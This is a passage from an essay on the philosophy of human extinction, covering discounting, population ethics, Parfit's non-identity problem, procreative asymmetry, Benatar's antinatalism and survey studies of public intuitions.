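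| Annual rate | Lives in 500 years that count as much as one today | Value of the one-in-a-million cut to future people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100 million lives |
| 1% | About 145 | About 10,000 lives |
| 3% | About 2.6 million | About 3,300 lives |

At a 1% discount rate, all 10¹⁴ future lives together count for about as much as ten billion lives today, so extinction would still be an immense loss, though far smaller than without discounting. At 3%, they count for less than the people now alive.

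These rates are hard to defend as judgements about what lives are worth. At 3%, saving one person now would be better than saving two million people in 500 years, even if we were certain of saving either. The Maastricht Principles forbid discounting for a similar reason. Greaves and MacAskill say that moral philosophers almost universally favour a zero rate, though only 38% of economists with relevant expertise agreed in a survey they cite.

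Economists also discount for reasons unrelated to the value of later lives. Future people may be richer, in which case an extra dollar would help them less, and they may not exist at all. With a 20% risk of extinction per century, humanity has about a one in three chance of lasting another 500 years. The constant-risk model already includes this risk, so discounting for it again would count it twice.

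### What different population views imply

The total view is one of several ways to compare populations of different sizes. On the average view, one outcome is better than another if the average well-being of everyone who ever lives is higher. On the critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its well-being is above some positive threshold. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist.

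| View | Case A: 99% die and the survivors recover | Case B: everyone dies | Case C: no one has children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Terrible, but most of the future remains | Vastly worse than A, if later lives would be good overall | Nearly as bad as B |
| Average | Bad because of the early deaths | Much worse than A only if later people would have raised the average | Bad only if later people would have raised the average |
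| Critical-level | Terrible, but the future remains | Vastly worse than A, if later lives would be above the threshold on average | Bad on the same condition |
| Person-affecting | Bad for the dead and the survivors | Slightly worse than A | Not worse, if everyone alive lives well |

On the total view with 10¹⁴ future lives, the 8.2 billion deaths account for less than a ten-thousandth of the loss in case B, so case C, in which nobody dies early, is nearly as bad. At a constant risk of 20% per century, however, we can expect only about 40 billion future lives, and the deaths make up about a sixth of the loss.

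The average view gives much less weight to the length of the future. If people so far have had an average well-being of 50 and later people would average 60, extinction makes the world worse, but it hardly matters whether it prevents a trillion lives or a thousand trillion. If later people would average only 40, extinction raises the overall average. On the critical-level view, the number of lives matters again, but more lives can make the world worse. With a threshold of 10, each life at 12 adds 2 and each life at 8 subtracts 2, even though the person at 8 is glad to be alive. A very long future of people at 8 would be a disaster, and case C would prevent it.

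A person-affecting view removes most of the astronomical numbers. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would deprive each person then alive of about 40 years of life on average. On this view, he thought, preventing extinction would be very important but comparable to fighting poverty and disease. He made an exception if people already alive might survive long enough to enjoy the benefits of settling space, since they would then have reason to want technology to develop quickly, even if that meant accepting somewhat less safety.

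Greaves and MacAskill reply that longtermism does not have to be about extinction. An authoritarian government might use advanced AI to take permanent control of the world, or an AI system might take control itself. A huge population could still exist afterwards, and work done now could make their lives better or worse. That difference matters a great deal on many person-affecting views, although on the narrowest versions we cannot compare futures that contain different people. The reply may succeed in defending longtermism, but it does not support the claim that extinction is astronomically bad.

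### Whether the future would be good

All the large figures depend on the assumption that later lives would be good on the whole. If they were bad, having more of them would make the future worse. Mogensen notes that Parfit, in his last years, said only that our descendants might make the future very good, and that this is much weaker than saying they will.

There is some evidence that most human lives are good. In a survey that Mogensen cites, about 84% of respondents worldwide described themselves as very happy or quite happy, though people may exaggerate. Counting animals makes the question much harder. In 2007 American farms produced nearly nine billion chickens for meat. Some writers think these birds have the most wretched lives of any farm animal, while others point to their ample food and low death rates. If their lives are bad and people continue to farm them on this scale, their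 suffering could outweigh a great deal of human happiness.

Humanity's effect on wild animals also makes it harder to judge whether human survival is good. Mogensen reports that the number of land vertebrates fell by an average of 28% over about forty years, largely because of human activity. If those animals had good lives, this counts against human survival. But many species produce huge numbers of young that die almost immediately, so some researchers believe that suffering outweighs happiness in nature. If so, a smaller wild population may be better. Humans might also increase the number of animals in the very long run, since only people could protect life on Earth from the brightening Sun.

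In Mogensen's analysis, the answer also depends on the theory of population. On the total view, the wild animals that humans displace could outweigh us if their lives are even slightly good, because there are so many of them. On the critical-level view, most of those lives might fall below the critical level, so their disappearance would count in favour of human survival. On the average view, human survival could be an improvement even if most future people wished they had never been born. Most creatures so far have been wild animals, and if their lives were bad on average, adding people whose lives were less bad would raise the average.

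Greaves and MacAskill accept that reducing extinction risk would not be good if the future would be bad on balance. They argue that it would still be worth trying to improve that future, for example by making advanced AI safer. If there is a 60% chance that future lives will be good on average and a 40% chance that they will be equally bad, the expected benefit of the one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk falls from 100 million future lives to the equivalent of 20 million. At even odds, the expected benefit to future people is zero, and if a bad future is more likely than a good one, it becomes a harm. The 8,200 expected lives of people now alive would still be worth saving for their own sake.

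## Whether people can be wronged by choices that decide who is born

Someone adding up well-being can compare two futures without asking whether the same people live in both. Lawyers and theorists of justice usually have to ask, because a claim must belong to somebody. This is difficult for the distant future, since many choices that affect it also decide who will exist to make a claim. Parfit (1984) named this difficulty in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, and gave examples that philosophers still argue about.

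### Why a policy changes who is born

Each of us grew from one egg and one sperm out of millions. If our parents had conceived even a few seconds earlier or later, a different sperm would almost certainly have reached the egg. Whether the resulting child would have been the same person is open to dispute, so Parfit claims only that anyone not conceived within a month of the actual date would never have existed. He also says that none of us would have existed if our parents had married other people.

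Large policies easily shift dates of conception by a month. A carbon tax might close a factory in one town and help open another elsewhere. Some workers move and marry people they would never have met. Others keep the same partner but work different shifts and conceive at a different time. Their children affect other people's lives and have children of their own. Parfit asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

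A policy that directly alters a small share of conceptions can quickly change who is born. Suppose it alters 10% of conceptions in every generation. A child can be the same person with or without the policy only if both parents are too. If affected and unaffected people pair up at random, the share who would have existed either way is 0.9 in the first generation and 0.9 × 0.9², or about 0.73, in the second. In each later generation, it is 0.9 times the square of the previous generation's share.

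| Generation | Years after the policy | Share who would have existed either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 90% |
| 2 | 60 | 73% |
| 3 | 90 | 48% |
| 4 | 120 | 21% |
| 5 | 150 | 4% |
| 6 | 180 | 0.1% |

After eight generations, a population of ten billion would probably include no one who would have been born whichever choice was made. This fits Parfit's estimates, which were three centuries at first and later one or two.

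Jörg Tremmel has argued that climate policy has an insignificant effect on who is born. *Climate change, intergenerational justice, and the non-identity effect* rejects his argument and holds that the size of the effect depends on which policies we compare. In its hypothetical example, a smaller direct effect only delays the change in who is born. If a policy directly altered 1% of conceptions, just 0.6% of people would be the same after nine generations as they would have been without the policy.

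### Three kinds of choice

The problem comes from choices that change who exists, not simply from distance in time. If I leave broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it a hundred years later, I have harmed that child, provided the same child would have walked there if I had buried the glass safely. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, uses the example of three women to distinguish the possible cases. Their children would all have lives well worth living.

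| What the choice affects | Example |
|---|---|
| Neither who exists nor how many | Ruth is pregnant. If she takes a painless treatment, her child will live to 80 and not die at 40. |
| Who exists, but not how many | Clare can conceive now and have a child who dies at 40, or wait two months and have a different child who lives to 80. |
| How many exist | Any child Sarah has will die at 40, so she must choose between such a child and none. |

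Ruth should obviously take the treatment, because refusing it would be much worse for her child. Parfit expects most people to think that Clare should wait and that Sarah may have her child. But conceiving now wouldn't be worse for Clare's child, who would otherwise never have existed.

Extinction, like Sarah's choice, changes how many people exist. It is the extreme case, because one option leaves nobody.

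### The depletion case

In Parfit's main example, a community must choose whether to conserve certain resources (Conservation) or use them up (Depletion). Depletion would make life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. By then, nobody alive would have existed if the community had chosen Conservation. Their lives would be harder than those of the people who would have lived under Conservation, but still worth living. Depletion is therefore not worse for them, or for anybody else.

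Four claims, each plausible by itself, conflict here:

1. We have a moral reason not to choose Depletion.
2. The people who live with its effects would never have existed under Conservation.
3. Having a life worth living is not worse for someone than never existing.
4. A choice cannot be bad unless it is worse for someone.

The last three claims imply that the first is false. The fourth is a person-affecting view, and Parfit thinks the case refutes it. Meijers notes that even theories of justice that cover all of humanity run into the problem, because they often explain injustice as someone being worse off than they would otherwise have been.

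Parfit describes two versions of the depletion case. After Greater Depletion, people live about as well as we will on average over the next century. After Lesser Depletion, they live much better than we do now, but far less well than other people would have lived under Conservation. Lesser Depletion is a hard case for any reply that tries to identify a victim, because the people who live after it are so well off.

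### Rights

One reply is that an act can violate a person's rights without leaving that person worse off. In an example from James Woodward, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, an airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life but still violated his right not to suffer discrimination. Woodward argues that, in the same way, people centuries from now will have a right that we not knowingly poison them when we have a safer option and no weighty excuse.

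Parfit replies that such people might waive the right. He describes a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been 14 when he was born, and his early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive and did not think she had wronged him. The philosopher David Velleman answers that being glad to have been born does not waive a right to a decent start. Parfit accepts that we cannot assume everyone would waive their rights, which matters when a policy affects millions of people.

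An account based on rights can also count too many choices as wrong. In an example by Gregory Kavka, a couple agree to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave, for $50,000. A right not to be born a slave explains why this is wrong, but it seems to make it equally wrong for an enslaved couple who cannot escape to have a child. Woodward can avoid this by making the right depend on whether a better option was available. Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, objects that Woodward never explains why people have some of these rights and not others. On his account, nobody has a right against an amputation that saves their life, yet people do have a right against radioactive waste even if they would never have existed without it.

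In *Why and How Should We Represent Future Generations in Policy Making?*, Beyleveld, Düwell and Spahn offer a foundation for such rights by deriving human rights from what anyone needs in order to act at all, such as life, health, food and freedom of action. These needs do not depend on who has them, so it makes no difference that another policy would have produced other people. This approach suits human rights law, in which people hold the right to life simply because they are human. The approach does not help with Lesser Depletion, since it is hard to see how people much better off than we are could have a right to be better off still.

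### Harm as a bad condition

Another reply keeps the idea of harm but drops the comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Seana Shiffrin imagines someone who drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift and hits the recipient on the head. In her view, the injury is still a harm, even though the gold more than makes up for it. Harman holds that an act harms people if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if they would not have existed without it. She compares their state with ordinary good health and a normal lifespan.

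Harman applies this to a lax policy on radioactive waste that will cause burns, deformities and fatal cancers. The people who live later will enjoy roughly the same benefits from being alive whichever policy we choose. But the lax policy also causes these injuries, and its only advantage is some convenience for us, which is not enough to justify it.

She also has a good answer to the argument that nobody can complain about an act they do not regret. If a man survives a Nazi concentration camp and the experience deepens his character so much that his life goes better overall, he may not wish that it had never happened, but the Nazis still wronged him.

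In his 2017 paper, Parfit argues against solutions based on either harm or rights by comparing two mothers, Clare and Sarah. Clare could have had a healthier child by waiting two months, whereas Sarah's only alternative was to remain childless. Both treat their children in exactly the same way, so if Sarah does not wrong her child, whatever is wrong with Clare's choice must come from the healthier child she could have had. Harman had already answered a similar argument. She would say that both mothers harm their children, but that Clare could have avoided doing so without remaining childless. We judge other harms this way too, since whether it is wrong to cut someone open depends on the reason for doing it. But Harman's answer relies partly on the good life that a different child would have had, so it concedes something to Parfit.

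Her account needs a list of bad conditions, and people will disagree about what belongs on it. It is also unclear how directly an act must cause the condition. Hanser, in *Harming and Procreating*, thinks that harm without comparison can explain how people who choose a risky energy policy harm those later exposed to radiation. He asks whether it also shows that parents harm a disabled child by conceiving it. Lesser Depletion is also a problem here, because people can be healthy, long-lived and prosperous yet less well off than others would have been.

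### Duties to whoever fills a role

Rahul Kumar, a contractualist, argues that we owe duties to people as members of a type. A woman planning a pregnancy owes certain care to her child, whoever that turns out to be, just as a builder owes a sound roof to whoever later lives in the house.

Parfit considers a simpler version, in which Clare's choice is worse for "her child" because that phrase can refer to either possible child. He compares this to a general who is always on the winning side because he switches sides whenever he is about to lose. That description of him is true, but it does not show military skill. Kumar's version is stronger because it claims that the child who exists was entitled to care that the mother did not take, without claiming that anyone is worse off.

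Basson and colleagues rely on a similar idea in their example of the residents of Mumbai in 2180. They cite Parfit for the point that we cannot identify these people individually. But Parfit's problem is that a different policy would lead to different people living there, which would be true even if we had a full list of the residents' names. He does not think that ignorance of a victim's identity removes blame. He says that someone who shoots an arrow into a distant wood and hits a stranger is guilty of gross negligence, although the archer has no idea who the stranger is. Referring to the residents as a class is a good answer to the worry about ignorance, but to answer Parfit, Basson and colleagues also need Kumar's claim, or Woodward's, that we can wrong people without making them worse off.

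### Injustice without harm, and overlapping lives

Axel Gosseries separates justice from harm altogether. In his view, a generation that takes more than its fair share acts unjustly even if this leaves nobody worse off. Gheaus and Meijers (2025), in *Injustice without Victims or Arguments from Generational Overlap?*, think this approach has serious theoretical drawbacks, though they may be worth accepting. They are more hopeful about arguments, also used by Gosseries, that start from people whose lives overlap.

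The non-identity problem does not affect our duties to anyone already born. Suppose a couple burn coal for forty years and have a daughter after the first ten. The coal they burned before her conception may have helped to determine who she is, but the coal they burn after her birth cannot, so she can complain about the later burning as she could about any other harm.

The argument needs a chain of duties to reach later generations, like the one Gheaus builds from each child's right to become a parent. Gheaus and Meijers believe such arguments justify more than Gosseries allows. They welcome this because theorists of justice would then have less need for impersonal values, by which an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for no one.

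### Accepting the conclusion, or doing without victims

David Boonin accepts that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for nobody. He agrees that such acts can make the world much worse, but denies that this makes them wrong. His examples include Wilma, who conceives a child with a genetic disease because she finds it inconvenient to take some pills first, and a wealthy society whose energy policy makes life slightly better now but kills tens of thousands of people five centuries later. Boonin admits it is hard to believe that neither Wilma nor the society does wrong.

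Boonin tries to make it easier to accept that such choices are not wrong by pointing out that we don't always have to do what would be best. Most people think it would be better to give a small sum that saves a distant child's life, but not wrong to keep the money. Parfit replies that this excuse depends on how much the giver would have to give up. If Wilma could have a healthy child without anyone giving anything up, but still chose the much worse outcome, she would have no such excuse. Boonin also suggests that we confuse these unusual cases with ordinary ones in which someone is made worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this unconvincing, since many people who know the difference still think Depletion is wrong.

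People who judge outcomes by impersonal welfare can explain what is wrong in the case without identifying a victim. In 1984 Parfit proposed a limited principle, Q: if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome in which people have a lower quality of life is worse. The total and average views both imply it, and it counts against both versions of Depletion, including the one on which most other replies fail.

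Parfit thinks it makes no moral difference whether a bad effect is worse for particular people. He imagines two medical programmes, only one of which can go ahead. The first treats pregnant women and prevents a disability in 1,000 children a year. The second advises women to delay conception by two months, so that 1,000 children without the disability are born in place of 1,000 different children with it. He considers the programmes equally worthwhile. In 2017 he acknowledged that many philosophers think we have weaker reasons to prevent a bad effect when it makes nobody worse off.

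*Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* points out that supporters of the impersonal approach can explain why the act is wrong but struggle to explain how it wrongs the apparent victims. In the slavery case, they can say the world would have been better with a free child in it. But the couple seem to have done something terrible to the child they actually had.

### When there is nobody left

In every version of Depletion, people are alive in 2400, and philosophers disagree about whether those people have a complaint. If everyone alive today freely chose not to have children (case C), nobody would be alive in 2400. The non-identity problem concerns choices that change which people exist, while extinction may mean that no future people exist.

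This is why most solutions to the first problem do not apply to the second. After extinction, nobody is left to hold a right, suffer an injury, live in Mumbai or receive a fair share.

Parfit discusses the principle that an act cannot be wrong unless it wrongs someone who exists or will exist. Someone who accepts both this principle and Woodward's account of rights could condemn a policy that poisons people in 2400 but see nothing wrong with case C. Boonin would also see nothing wrong with case C if it left nobody worse off. Parfit accepts that the principle has moral force, but thinks it leaves out our reasons to do good.

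Harman's solution to the non-identity problem could seem to favour extinction, because she gives much more weight to avoiding harm than to providing benefits, and if no one had children, there would be no future harm. She considers a version of the waste case in which serious injuries are inevitable a few generations from now unless humanity dies out first. She thinks it would still be permissible to have children, because extinction would be grave enough "even considered simply as a loss to us" and to the last generation. She can therefore defend having children by appealing only to the interests of people who will exist in any case.

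Only some impersonal principles cover both problems. Q compares only futures with equal numbers of people, so it doesn't apply to a future with no people. Under the total view, both Depletion and case C are wrong if later lives would be good overall. Near the end of his life, Parfit also wanted a single principle for both. He imagined everyone choosing a thousand-year life that would leave them infertile, and he believed this choice would be wrong. His argument requires that coming into existence can benefit a person, which many philosophers deny.

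Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, argues that we can solve the non-identity problem without taking that step. On his view, the suffering in a life can morally require us not to create it, while the happiness in a life can make creating it permissible but never required. If he is right, someone can object to Depletion without having any duty to keep humanity going.

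### An extinction in 2150

An extinction that our choices cause after we are dead falls between these cases. In the earlier example, a government buries waste today, and the waste leaks in 2150 and kills everyone then alive. Under the Maastricht Principles, the government violates the right to life of all these people, though hardly any of them have been born yet.

The non-identity problem complicates this, because burying the waste also affects who those people will be. In Parfit's version, an earthquake centuries from now releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about 40. They regret dying young, but not the policy, since without it they would never have been born. Parfit compares those who chose the policy with a careless driver whose victim loses a leg and so escapes conscription and death in a war. The driver is to blame because he could not have known that the injury would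 save a life, whereas people who understand the non-identity problem know in advance that their policy will not be worse for its victims. Parfit concludes that the objection to the policy may rest partly on a right to a full life, but must also rest on the fact that different people could have lived safely instead.

A man who kills his grown-up son cannot defend himself by saying that he fathered him, but his case differs from the burial of the waste. He could have had the son without killing him, whereas the single decision to bury the waste leads to both the lives and the deaths. In a closer example from Parfit, Ann can conceive only with a fertility treatment, which may give her a dormant infection that she passes on to her son twenty years later and that kills him at 40. Parfit thinks her choice is no worse than conceiving a child who runs the same risk from an inherited disease. Harman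 and Woodward can still object to burying the waste, because it causes early deaths and the government had a safer option.

If the leak comes in 2150, the objection does not depend on that dispute. On the invented figures above, about a fifth of the people born some 120 years after a policy would have existed anyway. With ten billion people alive, roughly two billion of them would have gone on living if the government had stored the waste safely. The policy is worse for them than safe storage would have been, so even Boonin's principle does not excuse it. If the leak came in 2400, there might be no such people, and the disagreement between Parfit, Harman and Boonin would matter much more.

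Later decisions could wrong people too. If engineers in 2120 discovered that the waste was about to leak and their government left it there, the government would be endangering people already alive, whatever had caused them to exist. If the leak made everyone infertile instead of killing them, the people of 2150 could complain that they had lost the chance to have children.

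## Whether people who are never born lose anything

In case C, where nobody has children, no one dies early and no descendants suffer from anything their ancestors did. If humanity's end is still bad in this case, one possible reason is that billions of people miss out on the lives they could have had. Many philosophers find this idea confused, since someone who never exists cannot miss out on anything. Others think it is enough that those lives would have been good for the people living them.

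### Happy children and miserable children

Suppose a couple learn that any child they conceive will live for a few years in constant pain. Nearly everyone would see this as a strong reason not to conceive. But if the child would be happy, few people think the couple ought to conceive for the child's sake. These judgments reflect what philosophers call the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have reason not to create miserable people but no reason, for their sake, to create happy ones. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) quotes Jan Narveson's 1973 remark that we want to make people happy but are "neutral about making happy people".

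The asymmetry is about what we have reason to do. The intuition of neutrality is a similar claim about outcomes, that an extra happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* recounts the philosopher John Broome's example of a couple who stay childless because they expect their own lives to go better without children. Many people think the couple do nothing wrong, and that the happiness of the child they might have had gave them no reason to have one, not even a slight reason outweighed by their own interests. Neutrality has a lower limit, because few people are neutral about adding someone whose life is terrible. It may also have an upper limit, above which a life is so good that adding it improves the world.

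If everyone in the future would have been happy, neutrality implies that the world loses nothing in case C. But any real future would include some terrible lives. Suppose 100 billion more people would live, and 1% would have lives not worth living. Someone who counts that billion against the future and gives the other 99 billion no weight must conclude that case C makes the world better. Parfit called a result of this kind the Absurd Conclusion. A supporter of the asymmetry could avoid it by letting happy lives cancel out terrible ones, but that would mean giving happy lives some weight.

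*On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) defends neutrality, even though Frick thinks we have moral reasons to ensure that humanity survives. One of his arguments uses Broome's example of road safety. The people a safer road saves will have children and grandchildren, whose combined well-being will usually be far greater than that of the people saved. Yet nobody counts these descendants when deciding whether to build a crash barrier. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that we may leave them out simply because we know so little about how their lives will go. When a policy is meant to help people not yet born, as research into genetic disease often is, we do count its effects on them.

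Beard and Kaczmarek also suggest that the asymmetry is popular partly because people believe would-be parents should be free to decide whether to have children. This seems right, and it matters for case C. We can excuse the childless couple because the decision is theirs and still think that the world would have been better with their child in it.

### Broome's greediness objection

Broome argues that neutrality is "greedy", meaning that it cancels out gains and losses that ought to count. A two-person version of Glover's infertility pill example illustrates this. Ann can take the pill, or she can have a daughter, Beth, and be worse off herself. The third outcome is included only for comparison.

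| Outcome | Ann's welfare | Beth's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Pill | 10 | Never exists |
| Costly child | 8 | 10 |
| Costless child | 10 | 5 |

Assume that 5 and 10 are both in the neutral range. "Neutral" cannot mean that a world with Beth is exactly as good as the same world without her. If that were true of Beth at 5 and also of Beth at 10, those two worlds would be equally good, and the second is clearly better. So it has to mean something looser, that the two worlds are not precisely comparable. The argument then runs as follows:

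1. Costless child is not worse than Pill, because Ann is at 10 in both and adding Beth is neutral.
2. Costly child is better than Costless child. The same two people exist, their total welfare is 18 rather than 15, and the worse-off person has 8 rather than 5.
3. Costly child is therefore not worse than Pill. If it were, Costless child, which is worse still, would also be worse than Pill, and step 1 rules that out.

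It is strange that Pill is not better than Costly child, because Ann is better off in Pill and the only other difference, Beth's existence, was meant to be neutral. Ann's loss of 2 should make Costly child worse, but Beth's existence somehow offsets it. Someone who believes in neutrality would probably also want to say that case C is an improvement if it makes everyone alive happier, but this argument rules that out.

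Frick defends neutrality against this objection. One possible defence is that the same thing happens whenever two options are hard to compare. If a woman cannot decide whether medicine or music would be the better career, a small pay rise for doctors probably won't settle the matter. We would expect this of two careers because each has much in its favour, but it is harder to accept of Beth's existence if her happiness gives us no reason to create her.

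### Existence as a benefit

If Ann takes the pill, Beth never exists, so there is no one for whom never existing could be worse than a good life. This undermines the most obvious argument that Beth loses something. Some philosophers reply that never existing has a value of zero for a person, the same as a life that is neither good nor bad. Beard and Kaczmarek reject this because it would give every unborn person as strong a complaint as someone we had forced to live such a life. Almost any moral principle affects who is born, so some unborn person could then reject nearly any principle.

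In his 2017 paper, Parfit got around this problem by arguing that existing can be good for Beth without being better for her than never existing. To see that her life is good for her, we only need to look at the outcome in which she is alive. Taking the pill is then worse for nobody, but it is less good for people, because it benefits them less than not taking it would have. We already think about misery in this way. A life of agony is bad for the child who lives it, and that explains why we shouldn't create the child, without any claim that non-existence would have been better for someone who never existed.

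This was a change from Parfit's 2011 view that people who never exist cannot give us personal reasons to create them, so we should appeal to the impartial reasons of people who do exist. In his later paper, Parfit also said he would return to the claim that an act is wrong only if it wrongs someone, but the paper, published after his death, does not return to it.

Beard and Kaczmarek use Parfit's idea against Finneron-Burns. She argues that wronging people means failing to take their interests into account. If we decide not to create someone, that person never exists to bear any burden, so we have not ignored anyone's interests. Following the philosopher Rivka Weinberg, she adds that existence is something a person needs to have interests, rather than an interest itself.

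Beard and Kaczmarek answer that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as avoiding burdens. Beth's reason for objecting to the pill comes from the outcome in which she exists and is glad to be alive. They answer Weinberg with the example of the miserable child. The kind of life it will have matters to that child, rather than existence as such, and the same should be true of a happy child. They think Frick, too, has no good grounds for dismissing the value of future lives.

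Finneron-Burns could reply that a miserable child would have a complaint against the couple who created it, whereas no one would have a complaint against a couple who didn't create a happy child. Beard and Kaczmarek think it begs the question to assume that only people who bear burdens have moral standing. But they admit that their arguments could not force a contractualist to change sides, and they call both positions legitimate.

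Their view faces a further difficulty. To avoid condemning every couple who use contraception, Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that a claim to be brought into existence could be weaker than an existing person's claim to be made better off. A couple's wish not to have a child could then easily outweigh that child's claim. But in case C every couple is in the same position. Contractualists compare claims one at a time, so the billions of unborn people in case C cannot combine their claims, and none of them has a stronger claim than the child of a single couple today. If one couple may stay childless, it is hard to see how these claims alone could make it wrong for everyone to do so. Someone who adds up benefits avoids this problem, because many weak reasons can add up to a strong one.

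### Reasons that do not depend on the unborn

Frick thinks we should keep humanity going because it has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, explains that Frick compares humanity in this respect to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. Responding properly to such things includes being disposed to preserve them. Humanity's value lies in things like our capacity for language, reason, morality and art.

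Frick's account has an advantage over theories that add up happy lives. If only the number of happy people mattered, it would make no difference whether trillions of them lived at once and then died out or lived one generation after another. Frick thinks we have a reason to make humanity last but not to make it more numerous, just as someone can cherish a thing without wanting more copies of it.

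Finneron-Burns objects that a duty to preserve humanity is partly a duty to create people. We can preserve the Great Sphinx of Giza without building more sphinxes, but humans die, so humanity, like a forest, survives only if new members replace the old ones. This seems more like a gap in Frick's account than a refutation of it, since he could say that we need only enough new people to keep humanity going.

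Fanciullo has a more serious objection. If humanity's existence is valuable for its own sake, survival could be better than extinction even if most of the people who would live had lives not worth living. In a simplified example with invented numbers, 100 more people will live if humanity survives, and each life is either just worth living (+1) or just not worth living (−1). If only their welfare counts, survival is better than extinction when more than half the lives are good. But if humanity's existence is worth an extra 10, survival is better even with 46 good lives and 54 bad ones, because the total is −8 + 10 = 2.

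Frick says that bad enough lives would outweigh or cancel the reason to preserve humanity. But Fanciullo thinks it would be arbitrary for humanity's extra value to disappear as soon as the lives are bad on balance. He concludes that we should prefer a view on which only the welfare of future people counts. Frick could instead accept that preserving humanity is worth a small net loss of welfare, as people accept some hardship to save a great building. That is not absurd, but the loss would fall on people who had no say and might wish they had never been born.

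Scheffler argues that much of what we value now depends on others living after us, so the living have a reason to want successors even if the unborn have no claims. But humanity will eventually have a last generation, and whichever generation that is would lose some of what it valued. The argument therefore gives each generation a reason to want not to be the last, but much less reason to care whether humanity lasts for a thousand more years or a billion. Fanciullo reports that Scheffler also thinks the value of humanity itself, apart from our attachments, gives us reason to extend the chain of generations indefinitely, in conditions that let people flourish. This view is close to Frick's and faces the same objection.

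In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard (2019) argue that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong our ancestors. Many of them gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for posterity, and extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. Similarly, if a woman gives part of her liver to a friend who then drinks himself to death, he has squandered her gift, even if she dies before finding out.

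Finneron-Burns replies that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. If a soldier died in 1944 so that later generations could live in freedom, several generations have already done so, and it is not obvious that his sacrifice is worthwhile only if people exist for another million years. She also objects that the argument assumes, without support, that existing is an important benefit. If the soldier's aim was that any descendants would be free, having none does not defeat it. If he died so that his people would continue, extinction would defeat his aim, but we would need a reason to think that his wish binds us. Our ancestors also made sacrifices for empires and religions that we feel no duty to keep going.

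The three ways of thinking about extinction can each make use of some of these arguments:

| Reason for survival | Human rights law | Theories of justice | Adding up well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence benefits the person created | No, since it recognises no right to be born | Only if possible people can have claims | Yes |
| Humanity has final value | Only as a responsibility that matches nobody's right, as in UNESCO's 1997 declaration | Not under Scanlon's contractualism, which excludes impersonal reasons | Only by adding a value besides well-being |
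| The living need successors | Not as a claim that others have children | Yes, as a complaint by living people | Yes, but it is tiny beside the lives lost |
| We owe it to past people | Hardly, since its claims belong to living people and perhaps future ones | Yes, if we can wrong the dead | Only if what happens after people die can affect how well their lives went |

### The case for letting humanity end

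The best-known defender of extinction is the philosopher David Benatar. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence always harms the person who comes to exist. His main argument compares a world in which someone exists with one in which that person never does:

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Its absence is good |
| Pleasure | Good | Its absence is not bad |

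Benatar argues that never existing has an advantage over existing because it avoids pain, and that existing has no corresponding advantage because someone who never exists isn't deprived of pleasure. He therefore thinks that even a very happy life with a little pain in it harms the person who has it. He also argues that most lives are much worse than the people living them believe.

Benatar's view does not commit him to killing anyone, because he distinguishes between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing. People who already exist usually have a strong interest in staying alive. He would regard case B as terrible and something like case C as the best way for humanity to end, although he accepts that the last generation might suffer as the population shrank.

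Benatar's table is attractive because it explains the procreation asymmetry and why we feel sorry for people suffering in a distant country but don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an empty island. Its weak point is the right-hand column, which counts the absence of pain as good even when nobody is there to enjoy the relief. If that is possible, it is not clear why the absence of pleasure cannot be bad when nobody is there to miss it. Parfit's account treats pleasure and pain alike, since a good life is good, and a bad life bad, for the person who lives it. The freedom of parents could then explain why nobody has a duty to have happy children.

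A person can also see nothing wrong with voluntary extinction without thinking that life is a harm. On this moderate view, case C wrongs nobody, and each couple has made a decision that was theirs to make. Someone who holds this view may still hope that humanity continues. In 1978, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought that humanity's adventure seemed worth continuing, but he regarded this as a personal preference rather than a moral principle. The moderate view is strongest when the choice is unanimous. In practice, some people would want children, and those already born would need younger people to look after them in old age.

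### Public opinion on extinction and extra lives

Philosophers often defend neutrality by saying that most people find it intuitive, a claim researchers can test. Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments on how people judge populations, with 5,776 participants in total. On average, participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. Caviola and colleagues also describe an earlier study by the economist Dean Spears, in which participants considered a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% thought the child's happiness and suffering would both be morally relevant to the decision, while 15% thought only the suffering would be.

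Support for creating happy people may not be very strong, though. Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint. People who agreed more strongly that it does were somewhat more likely to think extinction bad.

In their main experiments on Parfit's comparison, Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned 1,251 British and 855 American participants to one of five versions. They also gave two of the versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause. Only participants who ranked no catastrophe best and the total catastrophe worst then compared the two steps. The table shows how many of them thought the second step, from partial catastrophe to extinction, was the greater difference.

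| Version | British | American | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, with no further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Humans become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Deaths, with a reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
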